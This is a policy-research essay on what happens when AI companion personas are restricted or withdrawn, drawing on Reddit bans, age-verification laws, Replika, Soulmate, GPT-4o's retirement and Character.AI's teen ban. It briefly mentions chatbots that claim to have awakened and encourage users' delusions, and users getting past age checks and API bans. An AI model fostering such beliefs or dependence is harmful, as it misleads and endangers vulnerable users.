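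Daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average in the Trump community and by 73% in r/Incels, and both drew fewer newcomers. Posts per person rose by 31% and 123%, mostly because the people who moved were already heavy posters. The 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 incels who had kept their usernames had been unusually active on Reddit, and after the move their posting fell by about 43% and 31%, averaged so that a halving and a doubling cancel out. A service that receives the most devoted persona users could likewise record very heavy use per person even if each of them had cut down.

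However, among posts in the Trump community that mentioned its usual targets, such as Democrats, the toxic share rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier level. In r/Incels it didn't change significantly. If the 42% held for all posts, the Trump community would still have produced about a third fewer toxic posts, because 0.45 × 1.42 ≈ 0.64. This calculation has the same form as d·hd, with fewer people and more harm from each. It doesn't count anything that a smaller, angrier group did offline.

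The study had no comparison community that stayed on Reddit, and the murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed may have raised activity on the Trump site. The researchers also chose communities that had moved to public websites, where they could count posts. They couldn't have counted activity in private channels or with personas running on home computers.

A forum gets worse for everyone when half its members don't follow it elsewhere, but Moss needs only Ruth and a file. The losses that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found therefore probably overstate how many attachments would end when a company restricts a persona. Their results are more relevant to seeds, which need an audience. The fall in newcomers suggests that closing a forum where people share seeds could prevent new cases even if its regulars regrouped elsewhere.

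### Age checks on pornography sites

Since 2023, twenty-five US states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, blocked access in nearly all of those states, while its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. The result resembled one dominant vendor restricting access while its competitors stayed open.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data and a preregistered analysis plan to compare states that passed an age-verification law with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to match their searches before the law. Three months after the laws passed, the study found 51% fewer searches for the largest site that complied and 48.1% more for the largest that didn't. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location,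 also rose. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, reports a 47% jump in VPN searches in the week a law took effect.

A 51% fall in searches for one site and a 48.1% rise for the other can represent very different numbers of searches. If the first site had 1,000 searches and the second 500, the first would lose 510 and the second would gain only about 240, so the percentages alone don't show that nearly everyone switched sites. Google Trends gives relative rather than absolute numbers, so it can't supply these totals. It also locates people by their internet connection, so someone who turns on a VPN appears to be searching from another state.

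Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) avoided both problems in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by using a panel of about 555,000 computers and mobile devices. The devices' owners had installed software that recorded visits and their length, whether or not the owner used a VPN. The economists compared changes on devices in states that had lost access to Pornhub with changes over the same weeks in states that kept access or lost it later.

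For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 biggest sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, 30 stayed on restricted sites, 10 moved to unrestricted sites and 10 stopped. The economists attribute the continued use of restricted sites to VPNs. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, so measuring that site alone would greatly overstate the effect of the laws. The economists found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25.

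Of the 50 hours that the restrictions affected, about 30 stayed, 10 moved and 10 stopped. These are hours rather than people, so the drop could mean that a few people gave up entirely or that many watched slightly less. The estimates cover only about two months after each shutdown, and the panel contained no minors and no private browsing. Brown and colleagues say they can't tell whether anyone was better off for watching less, so the 10 hours that stopped may not be a reduction in harm.

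A VPN can restore access to Pornhub, and it could defeat a chatbot restriction that applies in only one country, but it can't restore a model that a company has retired everywhere. Pornography sites are also close substitutes for one another, whereas Moss on a new model may not seem like Moss. Both differences suggest that after a retirement fewer people would move and more would stop. But attachment gives people a stronger reason to keep trying. Ruth talks to Moss most evenings, while the average device in the panel spent about four and a half minutes a week on pornography sites, and two-thirds of devices never visited one.

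### What a test for personas would need

None of these fields supplies a value of d or hd that researchers could safely apply to personas. To measure them, researchers would have to recruit users before a restriction and follow them wherever they went. A panel like the one Brown and colleagues used could record visits to chatbot websites and apps, but researchers would still need a survey to cover models running offline. They should also try especially hard to reach people who stop answering, since some of them may be doing worst.

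A comparison group would supply the missing h0. A company could apply a restriction to randomly chosen users a few months before the rest. If the average distress score fell from 10 to 8 among restricted users and from 10 to 9 among those still waiting, the estimated effect would be a fall of one point rather than two. Waiting users might hear about the restriction and export their personas early or become distressed, which would distort the comparison. Researchers would therefore need measurements from before the announcement as well as before the restriction.

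Measuring new cases requires a different comparison. Someone in the waiting group can post a seed that a restricted user then tries on another service, so the two groups would affect each other. Staggering the restriction by country or language would reduce this problem, though online communities also span countries and languages. The researchers would also need to include people who had no persona at the start.

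Researchers should measure sleep, loneliness, false beliefs, spending, relationships and self-harm, and ask everyone the same questions whatever service they use. Traffic can't replace these measures, because a user who spends fewer hours with chatbots may be grieving.

Researchers would need a very large panel to detect a change in rare outcomes. If one user in 1,000 had a severe crisis each year, a panel of 5,000 would have about five, and a safeguard that halved the risk would leave two or three. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Researchers could measure loneliness well with a panel of this size, but to study suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions, they would probably have to link much larger groups to medical records, with the users' consent.

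Such a study would need both the company and outside researchers. The company knows who had a persona and when the restriction reached them, but it can't follow anyone who leaves. Before imposing the restriction, it could invite a random sample of affected users to join a panel run by independent researchers, who would keep in touch with them afterwards. Companion services have already imposed abrupt restrictions on attached users, but researchers who start studying those users afterwards have to reconstruct how they were doing before.

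## What happened when services restricted or withdrew companions

Between February 2023 and May 2026, companies changed or ended people's relationships with AI companions at least 30 times, on 19 platforms that included both companion services and general assistants (Do, Yuan and colleagues, *Disrupted Companionship*, 2026). Four cases have drawn particular attention: Replika's removal of erotic role-play, the closure of Soulmate, OpenAI's withdrawals of GPT-4o, and Character.AI's bar on open-ended chat for under-18s. Researchers and reporters found a great deal of distress in these cases, but they recorded much less about how many users moved to another service, stayed or stopped.

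### Replika, February 2023

Replika is a companion service on which each user talks to one continuing character. Erotic role-play had been part of some users' relationships with their companions. In February 2023, under regulatory and legal pressure, Replika removed it without telling users beforehand, though they could still talk to the same companions.

Do and colleagues summarise a study by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that the change could make a companion seem like a different individual. Users mourned the companion and their mental health worsened, although they could still talk to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* describes another case study, in which users treated the change as equivalent to the companion's death and felt betrayed by the company.

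We can't tell from this kind of grief where users went. Someone who writes that her companion has died may open the app again the next evening, rebuild the companion on a rival service, or delete her account. She may also keep Replika for ordinary conversation and go elsewhere for erotic role-play.

Replika's count of registered users, which it reported as more than 30 million in 2024, is little help in estimating how many people left, because people can stop using a service without closing their accounts. To estimate displacement, researchers would need to know how many people had used erotic role-play in January 2023, how many of them had left by the summer, and which services they were using by then. The accounts of the episode describe how users felt but include none of these numbers.

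### Soulmate, 2023

Soulmate, another companion service, closed completely. Do and colleagues report that it announced the closure about a week ahead, after organisational changes, and gave users no export tool, refund or other practical help. Users had to either rebuild their companion elsewhere or stop. The share who rebuilt would have shown how the users divided.

The researcher Jaime Banks collected open-ended answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. Many described a death, whether literal or metaphorical, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. This is good evidence that users move companions when a service closes, and it predates the accounts of porting from ChatGPT by two years.

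How people responded also depended on what they thought the companion was. The users Banks heard from saw it as a person, an idea, a body of data, a platform or a function. Those who thought it could exist apart from the app might try to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to Soulmate's app were more likely to grieve for something they could not recover. Before announcing a closure, a company could therefore ask users what they think their companion is to help predict how many will move.

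Banks's study can't show what share of all users rebuilt their companions. People who were willing to write about losing a companion had probably cared more about it than the average user did. Even a random sample of 58 people would give only a rough estimate. If half of them had rebuilt their companion, the true share among all users could plausibly have been anywhere from 37% to 63%. Banks also collected the answers around the time of the closure, which was too early to show whether the new versions lasted. A user who spent the first weekend rebuilding a companion might have given up on it a month later, and should then be counted among those who stopped.

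### GPT-4o, August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within days, after many users protested, it brought GPT-4o back as an option. The people affected had used the model for many purposes, and only some of them were attached to a persona.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* examines 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and sorted them by what the writer had lost. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of being "in full grief mode", and another said that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to their business. A rival's model that wrote equally well might satisfy the second user, but even one that wrote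 better would not replace what the first had lost.

The study draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between two responses open to a dissatisfied customer, leaving (exit) and staying to complain (voice). Posts about moving to another service were rare, and the study suggests two reasons. ChatGPT had become so central to many users' work and studies that it was hard to leave. Many users also thought that their companion existed only in GPT-4o, so a rival could not provide it. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. For such a user, only OpenAI could bring Rui back, so it made sense to pressure the company.

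The way OpenAI made the change also seems to have affected the protest. The researchers searched the posts for words about losing a choice and for claims about users' rights. Rights claims appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of the rest, a ratio of 1.85 (95% interval 1.28 to 2.68). Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (51.6%) made rights claims. Expressions of grief and attachment showed no such pattern. This suggests that people who felt coerced were more likely to respond to the loss with public demands, though the study can't show that the coercion caused this.

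This explains why people protested, but it is weaker evidence that they stayed. Someone who had already moved to Claude had less reason to post under a hashtag asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the collection ended a week after the withdrawal, by which time OpenAI had relented. Users had little time to find out whether a companion could survive a move, and those who regained access no longer needed to try. Later in the year, Lee and colleagues interviewed people who had taken companions out of ChatGPT after stricter guardrails gave them another reason to leave.

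### Model changes in one companion forum

For *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a community in which nearly everyone had a companion. The posts ran from the community's start in December 2024 to August 2025, when it had more than 27,000 members. A program grouped the posts by meaning, and the team used a language model to describe the groups and classify each post in more detail.

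One of the six main groups, with 252 posts (16.73%), was about coping with model updates and loss. About 68 of these posts described a rupture or bereavement, and about 56 discussed ways to preserve a companion through a change. Others were about a companion's personality drifting, its voice, or money. One user had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to GPT-4o. Another called the week without the model "crushing" and ranked the day it returned among the five best of their life.

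OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o did not satisfy everyone. One user found ChatGPT much stricter afterwards and said it would hardly go further than a kiss. Someone in this position appears in the company's records as a user who kept the model, although to them OpenAI had withdrawn part of the companion.

Posts about moving were less common. The language model identified platform switching in 2.9% of all posts (about 44) and the use of local or open-source models in 1.3% (about 20). In another 3.5%, users had relationships with companions on several services at once. One user expected to stay because of how much the companion had developed, but thought it would be foolish "not to have a plan B". Such a user may have a saved file and an account with another vendor but never move.

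The 2.9% figure is a share of popular posts rather than people, and most of the collection period came before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so it does not show how many attached users switch when a company withdraws a model. A member who moved without difficulty might never write a popular post about it, while one dramatic move could lead to several. The classification was also rough. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeated it with a second language model, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately, which matters a great deal for a category of about 44 posts.

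The forum's members also mostly described good experiences. Of the posts, 25.4% reported a clear net benefit from the companion, 3.0% reported a clear net harm, and 9.5% mentioned emotional dependence. These numbers probably understate harm, because the forum welcomes people who are happy with their companions. Still, a person who moves a companion to another service isn't necessarily continuing a harmful relationship.

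### The cooling that Lopez noticed

Lopez noticed that activity around Spiral Personas declined after August 2025, whereas Lee and colleagues found people moving companions to Grok, Claude and other services in the same months. The two observations are compatible because they are mostly about different people. Moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI prohibit discussion of whether AI is conscious and, outside designated threads, require posts to be at least 95% human-written. Many of Lopez's cases would have broken both rules, since their posts were mostly written by a chatbot that claimed to have awakened. A forum for romantic companions could therefore be full of advice about moving while forums for awakened personas grew quiet.

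The cooling may also have been mostly a drop in new cases. After August, new ChatGPT users got GPT-5 by default and had to select GPT-4o if they wanted it, so fewer newcomers would have come across the model with which most of Lopez's cases began. People who move already have a companion, so moves could easily have continued at a steady rate while new cases fell.

Some of the people who stopped posting may also have moved. Someone could write to them and ask whether they still talk to the persona and, if so, on which service. Even 50 answers would be informative, although people who had recovered might be more willing to reply than those who had not.

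### GPT-4o's retirement and the 0.1% figure

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026 but kept it available through the API. In explaining the decision, the company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. This figure does not show that almost nobody was affected, or that almost nobody could have left.

Lopez's essay used a figure of roughly 190 million daily ChatGPT users in 2025. If 0.1% of them chose GPT-4o on a given day, that would be 190,000 people. The number who cared about the model could be higher, because a daily figure leaves out anyone who didn't use it that day. If these people chose GPT-4o on one day in three, on average, about 570,000 people would be using it in total. Many of them may have had no persona and just preferred the way it wrote.

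The 0.1% figure also describes usage before the retirement. Calculating a departure rate requires knowing how many people used GPT-4o beforehand and how many of them had left ChatGPT some weeks afterwards. Suppose GPT-4o had 190,000 users. The departure rate would be 10% if 19,000 left and 90% if 171,000 left, but the 0.1% figure would be the same in both cases. OpenAI could not have seen the difference in its total number of users either, because losing even 171,000 of 190 million users would be a drop of only 0.09%.

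Earlier departures may have helped make the figure so low. By early 2026, people who disliked the previous August's changes had had almost six months to leave. Anyone who had moved a companion to Grok in October no longer chose GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Others had presumably got used to the newer models or lost interest. The declining share of users doesn't show how many people took their companions elsewhere and how many adapted or lost interest, which researchers studying displacement need to know.

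Only OpenAI could have made the first count, and it could have made half of the second. It knows which accounts regularly chose GPT-4o and whether they were still active in March, but it can't see whether the account owners had taken a companion to another service. The studies of #Keep4o and r/MyBoyfriendIsAI both end in August 2025, and Lee and colleagues finished collecting data in December, so none of these studies covers the final retirement.

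### Character.AI, November 2025

Unlike Replika, Character.AI lets users talk to any number of characters, most of them made by other users. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The ban was to take effect by 25 November, with limits on chat time until then (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*). The first limit was two hours a day.

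Character.AI put more effort into the transition than Replika or Soulmate had. Dr. Web's *Teens weinen tagelang um ihre KI-Freunde*, a German summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that teenagers received warnings, could download their chats and had time to say goodbye. The heaviest users could chat for an hour a day for a while longer. On the day chat ended, the company introduced Stories, in which a user picks two or three characters and a genre and makes choices as the plot unfolds. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* compares it to a choose-your-own-adventure game and notes that it does not offer the same back-and-forth conversation.

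Some teenagers were very upset. A 13-year-old quoted in Dr. Web's summary said she was losing the memories she had made with the bots, and a 16-year-old in Ontario had been spending five to eight hours a day with them. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, some users accepted the need for protection and suggested sensible limits, including a block on sexual material. But they objected to also losing comfort and creative play, and they asked for time to adjust and something to use instead.

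Young people had used the service for much more than attachment. Before the bar, researchers analysed 2,236 posts by 13-to-17-year-olds in Character.AI's official community on the chat platform Discord, and they describe the results in Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*. Some teenagers went to "comfort bots" when they felt low, but others built fictional worlds, and 59% had created their own characters. One had written a three-book saga through conversations with characters. If that writer now uses another service for a fourth book, the activity has moved but may never have been harmful.

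#### Downloads, visits and surveys

Figures for the whole service don't measure what the barred users did. Character.AI had more than 20 million users of all ages, and Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI, the Companion App That's Getting Sued* estimated that people had downloaded the app 35 million times by October 2024. Monthly downloads rose from about 1.1 million in the first half of 2024 to more than 4 million in the summer, then fell when schools reopened. Appfigures took the summer rise as a sign that many of the users were children. The estimate provides a baseline from a year before the bar, but any comparison with it has to allow for school holidays.

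The service did not visibly shrink after the ban. DemandSage, a site that compiles statistics, reports 181.2 million visits to Character.AI's website in November 2025, 191.2 million in December and 194.4 million in January 2026. Visits rose about 7% over the two months, but the figures include adults, and the Christmas holidays fell within the period. Users affected by the ban could also still visit the site for Stories.

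These totals can't show whether the bar on under-18s worked. Suppose, for illustration, that under-18s made 10% of the November visits, or about 18 million. If they all stopped visiting, adult visits would have had to grow by 19% to reach the January total. If they all stayed by giving a false age and visited as often as before, adult visits would have had to grow by only about 8%. The published numbers are consistent with either case.

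Some teenagers may have stayed on Character.AI by getting past its age limits. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), the research paper on the Discord posts, describes enforcement of those limits as weak, says it is easy to sign up with a false age and cites anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. The company introduced a new age-check tool along with the bar on minors, which may have made this harder. A teenager who gets past the check hasn't moved to another service but may still be worse off than before, because Character.AI had earlier given teenagers a version that restricted romantic and mature conversations, and someone who passes as an adult no longer has that protection.

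Teenagers had other services to choose from. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, 62.1% of the teenagers' posts that named any platform mentioned Character.AI, and 2.6% mentioned Janitor AI. Parents mentioned the companion service PolyBuzz more often than teenagers did. Finding out whether the bar sent users to these services would require comparing the shares before and after November 2025, and even then Reddit posts would be a poor substitute for a survey. A good survey would ask the same teenagers twice which services they used and for how long, and would keep their answers private from their parents and the companies.

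The bankruptcy of Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, may produce better numbers. The company filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a company's debts, in October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) raises the question of who will end up with millions of private conversations. Companies in Chapter 11 often keep operating, so the filing doesn't mean that adults have lost their characters. If the service did close, it would repeat the Soulmate shutdown with far more users, and researchers might be able to recruit some of them beforehand.

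### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues looked for what such events have in common. They began with the 79 companion and chat apps on Google Play that had at least a million downloads, and searched the news for each app's name together with words such as "ban", "retire" and "shut down". They searched separately for services that had already disappeared. They included an event only if the company had caused it and it affected people who already had a companion. They also required evidence of a negative reaction unless users had lost access completely, so the list leaves out changes that users accepted quietly.

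The team sorted the events by what changed and, separately, by the reasons that companies or news reports gave.

| What changed | Events | With a safety or regulatory reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service, character or model disappeared | 11 | 5 | Soulmate's closure |
| The model behind a companion changed | 4 | 1 | Character.AI's move to a model called PipSqueak 2 |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | 1 | Replika's erotic role-play |
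| Users could talk less, or keep less of the history | 7 | 2 | Character.AI's bar on under-18s |
| The permitted kinds of conversation narrowed | 5 | 5 | ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations to other models |
| One way of reaching the service disappeared | 2 | 1 | An app's removal from iPhones |
| Total | 30 | 15 | |

Safety or regulation was a reason for half of the disruptions. Eleven had commercial or organisational reasons and five came from ordinary product development, with one event counted twice. The safety category is broad enough to include Character.AI's removal of characters after copyright claims, which was not an attempt to protect users from harmful personas. In the other half, users lost companions for reasons unrelated to safety, so such losses are a regular occurrence. A company that never imposed a safeguard could still run out of money, as the maker of Moxie, a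 companion robot for children, did.

The researchers also rated each event on four features that a company could assess in advance. In 22 of the 30 events, users lost something they had relied on to keep up the relationship, such as a particular model or a kind of conversation. Nine events directly affected a vulnerable group, such as children. In 20, the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand. In 22, it offered no transition support, such as exports, temporary access to the old version, refunds or mental health resources.

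#### What changed in the forums

Do and colleagues could identify a clear starting date and an active Reddit forum for 19 of the events. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums devoted to the services, covering the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after it. They then applied classifiers built by earlier researchers, which use the words in a text to label it as expressing anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and calculated the daily share of posts and comments with each label. They measured grief with a list of words scored for how positive and how emotionally intense they are.

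Distress in a forum can rise for reasons unrelated to a companion, so the team also tracked r/movies, r/mentalhealth and r/alexa over the same days. In simplified form, their model for one event is:

η(t) = α + βt + λ·x(t) + D(t)·(θ + ψt)

Here η(t) is the expected level of a measure such as anxiety on day t, where day 0 is the start of the disruption. The usual level is α, and β is the trend already under way. The levels in the three comparison forums are x(t), and λ describes how closely the companion forum followed them. D(t) is 0 before the disruption and 1 from then on. The two quantities of interest are θ, the immediate jump, and ψ, the change in the daily trend afterwards. The researchers fitted the 19 events together, so the estimate for an event with little data drew partly on the others.

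For an event with average ratings on the four features, they found these immediate changes:

| Expression | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Odds up 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | Odds up 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | Odds up 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Emotional intensity of grief words | Up 0.23 standard deviations | About −0.13 to 0.58 |

The last two intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no change in either. Do and colleagues kept these results because they used a different test, which allows at most 5% of reported effects, on average, to point in the wrong direction. On that test, a rise in suicidal expression is much more likely than a fall, but its size is very uncertain. The effects are also modest in absolute terms. If the classifier had been labelling 100 of every 10,000 posts as suicidal, an 11.5% rise in the odds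 would bring that to about 111.

The effects varied widely between events. When users lost something they had relied on for the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 45.6% compared with other events (interval 10.2% to 90.9%), and the odds of loneliness by a further 35.2% (2.7% to 77.4%). When the company offered no transition support, the odds of loneliness rose by a further 49.2% (7.2% to 108%). Stress and depression also rose more after such losses, as did depression when there was no support, but those intervals include zero.

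In events where users lost more, the grief words were more intense but also more positive on average, although both intervals again include zero. This may be because people saying goodbye write about love and gratitude as well as pain, but the study did not test that explanation.

The finding on support suggests that a developer could make a necessary restriction less painful. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues that Do and colleagues cite, people who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly. However, only 8 of the 30 events had any transition support, and not every event went into the model, so the comparison depends on few cases. Companies that offered support may also have been more careful in other ways. Some forms of support, such as letting users export old conversations, also make it easier to take the companion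 elsewhere.

The study found no clear difference for events that affected vulnerable groups. This is weak evidence that children cope as well as adults, because there were few such events and a service's forum contains posts from all its users. If 14-year-olds lost their companions and adults did not, the adults' posts could hide the effect.

#### A cost of disruption, and no measure of displacement

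Do and colleagues measured what people wrote in the forum of the service that had changed. They did not know which writers stayed with that service, moved to another or stopped, so they could not calculate the harm to each group, which an estimate of displacement requires. The results are evidence that disruption harms users, and a company should weigh that harm against the benefits of a safeguard even if no users move.

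The classifiers also could not measure anyone's state of mind. A forum's daily share can rise because its members feel worse, or because distressed people who had never posted before arrive to complain. The topic can also affect the share. Some restrictions followed a user's suicide, and members who discussed that death would probably have used words that a classifier associates with suicidal thoughts. The comparison forums account for general changes in mood, but not for a topic discussed mainly by users of one service.

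Migration could even make the later figures look better. Stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend. At that rate the initial rise would disappear in roughly 15 days, though this interval also includes zero. The extra loneliness in events without support faded faster, and at the estimated rate would have gone in about ten days. People may have been getting used to the change. But distress in the old forum would also fall if the most distressed users rebuilt their companions on another service and stopped posting there, whether or not they felt any better. Do and colleagues list migration among the possible explanations.

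Researchers could use the same Reddit archive to make a first estimate of how many people moved. They could check whether accounts active in one service's forum before a disruption were more likely to start posting in a rival's forum afterwards than similar accounts from services that had not changed. Do and colleagues used only daily totals for whole forums, partly to protect people who had written about grief and suicidal thoughts, so a study that followed individual accounts would need stronger privacy safeguards. It would also miss everyone who changed username, never posted, or now ran the companion at home.

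## Coordination without a law: shared suppliers, tests and norms

A company that restricts a persona may lose the subscribers who want it. If it expects a rival to take them, it may decide not to restrict the persona, even if it would prefer that every company did. Where no law requires a restriction, pressure to restrict personas has to come from lawsuits, from suppliers that many services share, or from standards that companies adopt together.

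### Why a vendor might not restrict alone

Suppose two vendors, A and B, each choose whether to restrict or permit harmful personas. The table gives invented payoffs for each vendor, with A's first.

| | B restricts | B permits |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A permits | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by permitting, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restricts, and 2 instead of 1 if B permits. The same is true for B, so both permit and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restricted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

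If permitting exposes a vendor to lawsuits with an expected cost of 2, A's payoff from permitting falls to 2 if B restricts and to 0 if B permits. Restricting is then better in both cases (3 against 2, and 1 against 0). Any expected cost above 1 has this effect, because permitting gains a vendor exactly 1 whatever the other does. But a start-up that sees only a 40% chance of still having money to pay when a court rules against it would count a cost of 2 as 0.8, and would permit.

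OpenAI faced nearly a dozen lawsuits over GPT-4o when it retired the model from ChatGPT, according to Futurism's *As OpenAI Pulls Down the Controversial GPT-4o*. just4o.chat, a service for people who missed the model, has tried to lower its own risk with terms of use that require users who choose older versions of GPT-4o to accept a long list of possible harms, including dependence, social isolation and "long-term psychological effects". A court might not enforce such terms, but they may reassure a small company enough to offer the model.

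The two vendors could also reach 3 each without lawsuits if they expect to face the same choice many times. Suppose each restricts for as long as the other does, and permits permanently once the other has permitted. A vendor that permits first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so it should keep restricting if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if each vendor can see what the other permits. A third vendor that always permits can still take users from both.

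#### Whether attached users are worth competing for

The game applies only if attached users bring in enough money to influence a vendor's decision, and for OpenAI they probably don't. If 190,000 people used GPT-4o each day before its retirement, and each paid $28 a month (the price of the top plan at gpt4oll, another replacement service), they would bring in about $64 million a year. That would transform a small company but make little difference to OpenAI. Keeping an old model also costs money, because the company has to support it, evaluate it and monitor its safety, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*.

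OpenAI did act alone in retiring GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in October 2025 to keep the model for paying adults, and that more than 20,000 people later signed petitions over its removal. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026). OpenAI went ahead anyway, so its payoffs at that point were probably not those in the table.

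The table describes companion services better, because most of their business comes from attached users. Janitor AI, a site for role-play with user-written characters, reached a million users 17 days after it opened in June 2023 and had about 3 million by September, according to its founder. Ex-Human, which makes companion apps, charges from $50 a month for heavier use and claims that its users spend more time per person than ChatGPT's. A large general vendor may therefore restrict personas on its own while companion services keep offering them, and some of the users it turns away will move to those services.

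Large vendors still compete for some of the same people. Janitor AI's founder, Jan Zoltkowski, wrote in The Information that xAI, Meta and OpenAI had each decided to allow erotica in their chatbots within about four months of one another in 2025. This looks like the lower right corner of the table, but many more adults may want erotica than want an "awakened" persona, and a company can allow erotica while restricting such personas.

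### Suppliers that many services share

A supplier that many services depend on can impose a restriction on all of them without their agreement, but each type of supplier can affect only part of a service.

| Supplier | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Remove an app, require a higher age rating or close the developer's account | The service's website, and other stores |
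| API provider | Refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw a model | Services that use another provider or an open-weight model |
| Payment firm | Stop card payments to a service | Free services, and those that take other forms of payment |
| Model-hosting site | Remove a model, or require users to accept conditions before downloading it | Copies that people already have, and files they share directly |

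#### App stores

The companion service SpicyChat lost its place in Apple's App Store, and its iPhone app later stopped working even for people who had installed it. Do and colleagues attribute this to app-store policy, which also affected the companion app Chai. SpicyChat's users mostly lost convenience, because they could still reach the same companions on its website. Chen reported in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* that Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, disappeared from Apple's US store for unspecified "technical reasons" but remained on Google Play.

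Apple can inspect an app and its advertising but does not see users' conversations, so it may miss a problem until someone points it out. It removed three apps that offered to create nonconsensual nude images only after 404 Media sent it links. Apple also enforces its rules unevenly. Its guidelines forbid overtly sexual material, yet 9to5Mac noted that Ani, a companion in xAI's Grok app, readily described virtual sex to a journalist while the app was rated 12+. In 2026 the App Store also carried an app called *Spicychat AI*, possibly unrelated to SpicyChat, that was advertised in its listing as offering conversations without filters.

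The most severe penalty is closing a developer's whole account. In *Our App Store Rejection Appeal*, the maker of DreamGF AI Girlfriend says Apple closed its account after the app ran into compliance problems, although the company's best-known product was a music app. This is only the developer's side, but if it is accurate, a company with several products risks far more than its companion app's income, which gives it a strong reason to follow the rules.

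The reported grounds in these cases did not include emotional dependence or the encouragement of delusions. An app store could add a rule against them, but reviewers would need to hold long conversations with each app to enforce it. A ten-minute check would find Ani's sexual talk much more easily than it would find a persona like Anima, which took more than a hundred turns to develop.

#### API providers

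Janitor AI originally ran on OpenAI's models. Zoltkowski told Fortune that GPT-4 was the best chatbot for companions if users prompted it correctly. In July 2023 OpenAI sent the company a cease-and-desist letter over sexual content, and the site lost access to the API.

Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* (2023) reports that some users mourned companions they could no longer talk to, while others opened their own OpenAI developer accounts and entered the credentials in Janitor AI. OpenAI then received the same kinds of request from individual customers instead of one company. These users paid up to 12 cents for 750 words of output. If Moss writes 1,500 words an evening, Ruth would pay about $7 a month at that price, plus the cost of the text she sends.

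OpenAI also closed some of these individual accounts. Several people asked how to get theirs back in a thread on its developer forum titled *Janitor ai account terminated*. One banned user told Semafor that if OpenAI banned her again, she would open another account with a phone number bought online for less than a dollar. Meanwhile, Zoltkowski began building his own model from an open-source one and trained it on conversations he had selected from the site.

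The cutoff had some effect, since users were still complaining three months later and said that good alternatives were hard to find. But it also gave Janitor AI a reason to stop depending on OpenAI, and no API provider can cut off a service that runs its own model. Zoltkowski writes in The Information that the ban "quietly disappeared" after a few months.

API providers can now act more selectively. OpenAI's *Changelog* says that since June 2026 developers have been able to request moderation scores for both the user's message and the model's reply, and to see on a dashboard which requests OpenAI has blocked, sorted by an identifier for each end user. A companion service could use these to help one person in trouble without interrupting everyone else. But the service has to request the scores and send the identifiers, and a company that advertises itself as a refuge from OpenAI's restrictions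 has little reason to do either.

#### How long GPT-4o stayed available

OpenAI itself supplied GPT-4o to services that offered it after its removal from ChatGPT. When the company first withdrew the model, Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there might be a "small but determined rush" to outside chat services that used the API.

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o and withdrew them on different dates. The table combines the company's ChatGPT announcement with two editions of its *Deprecations* list.

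| Version | Notice given | End of access | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
| May 2024 version in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| August and November 2024 versions in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

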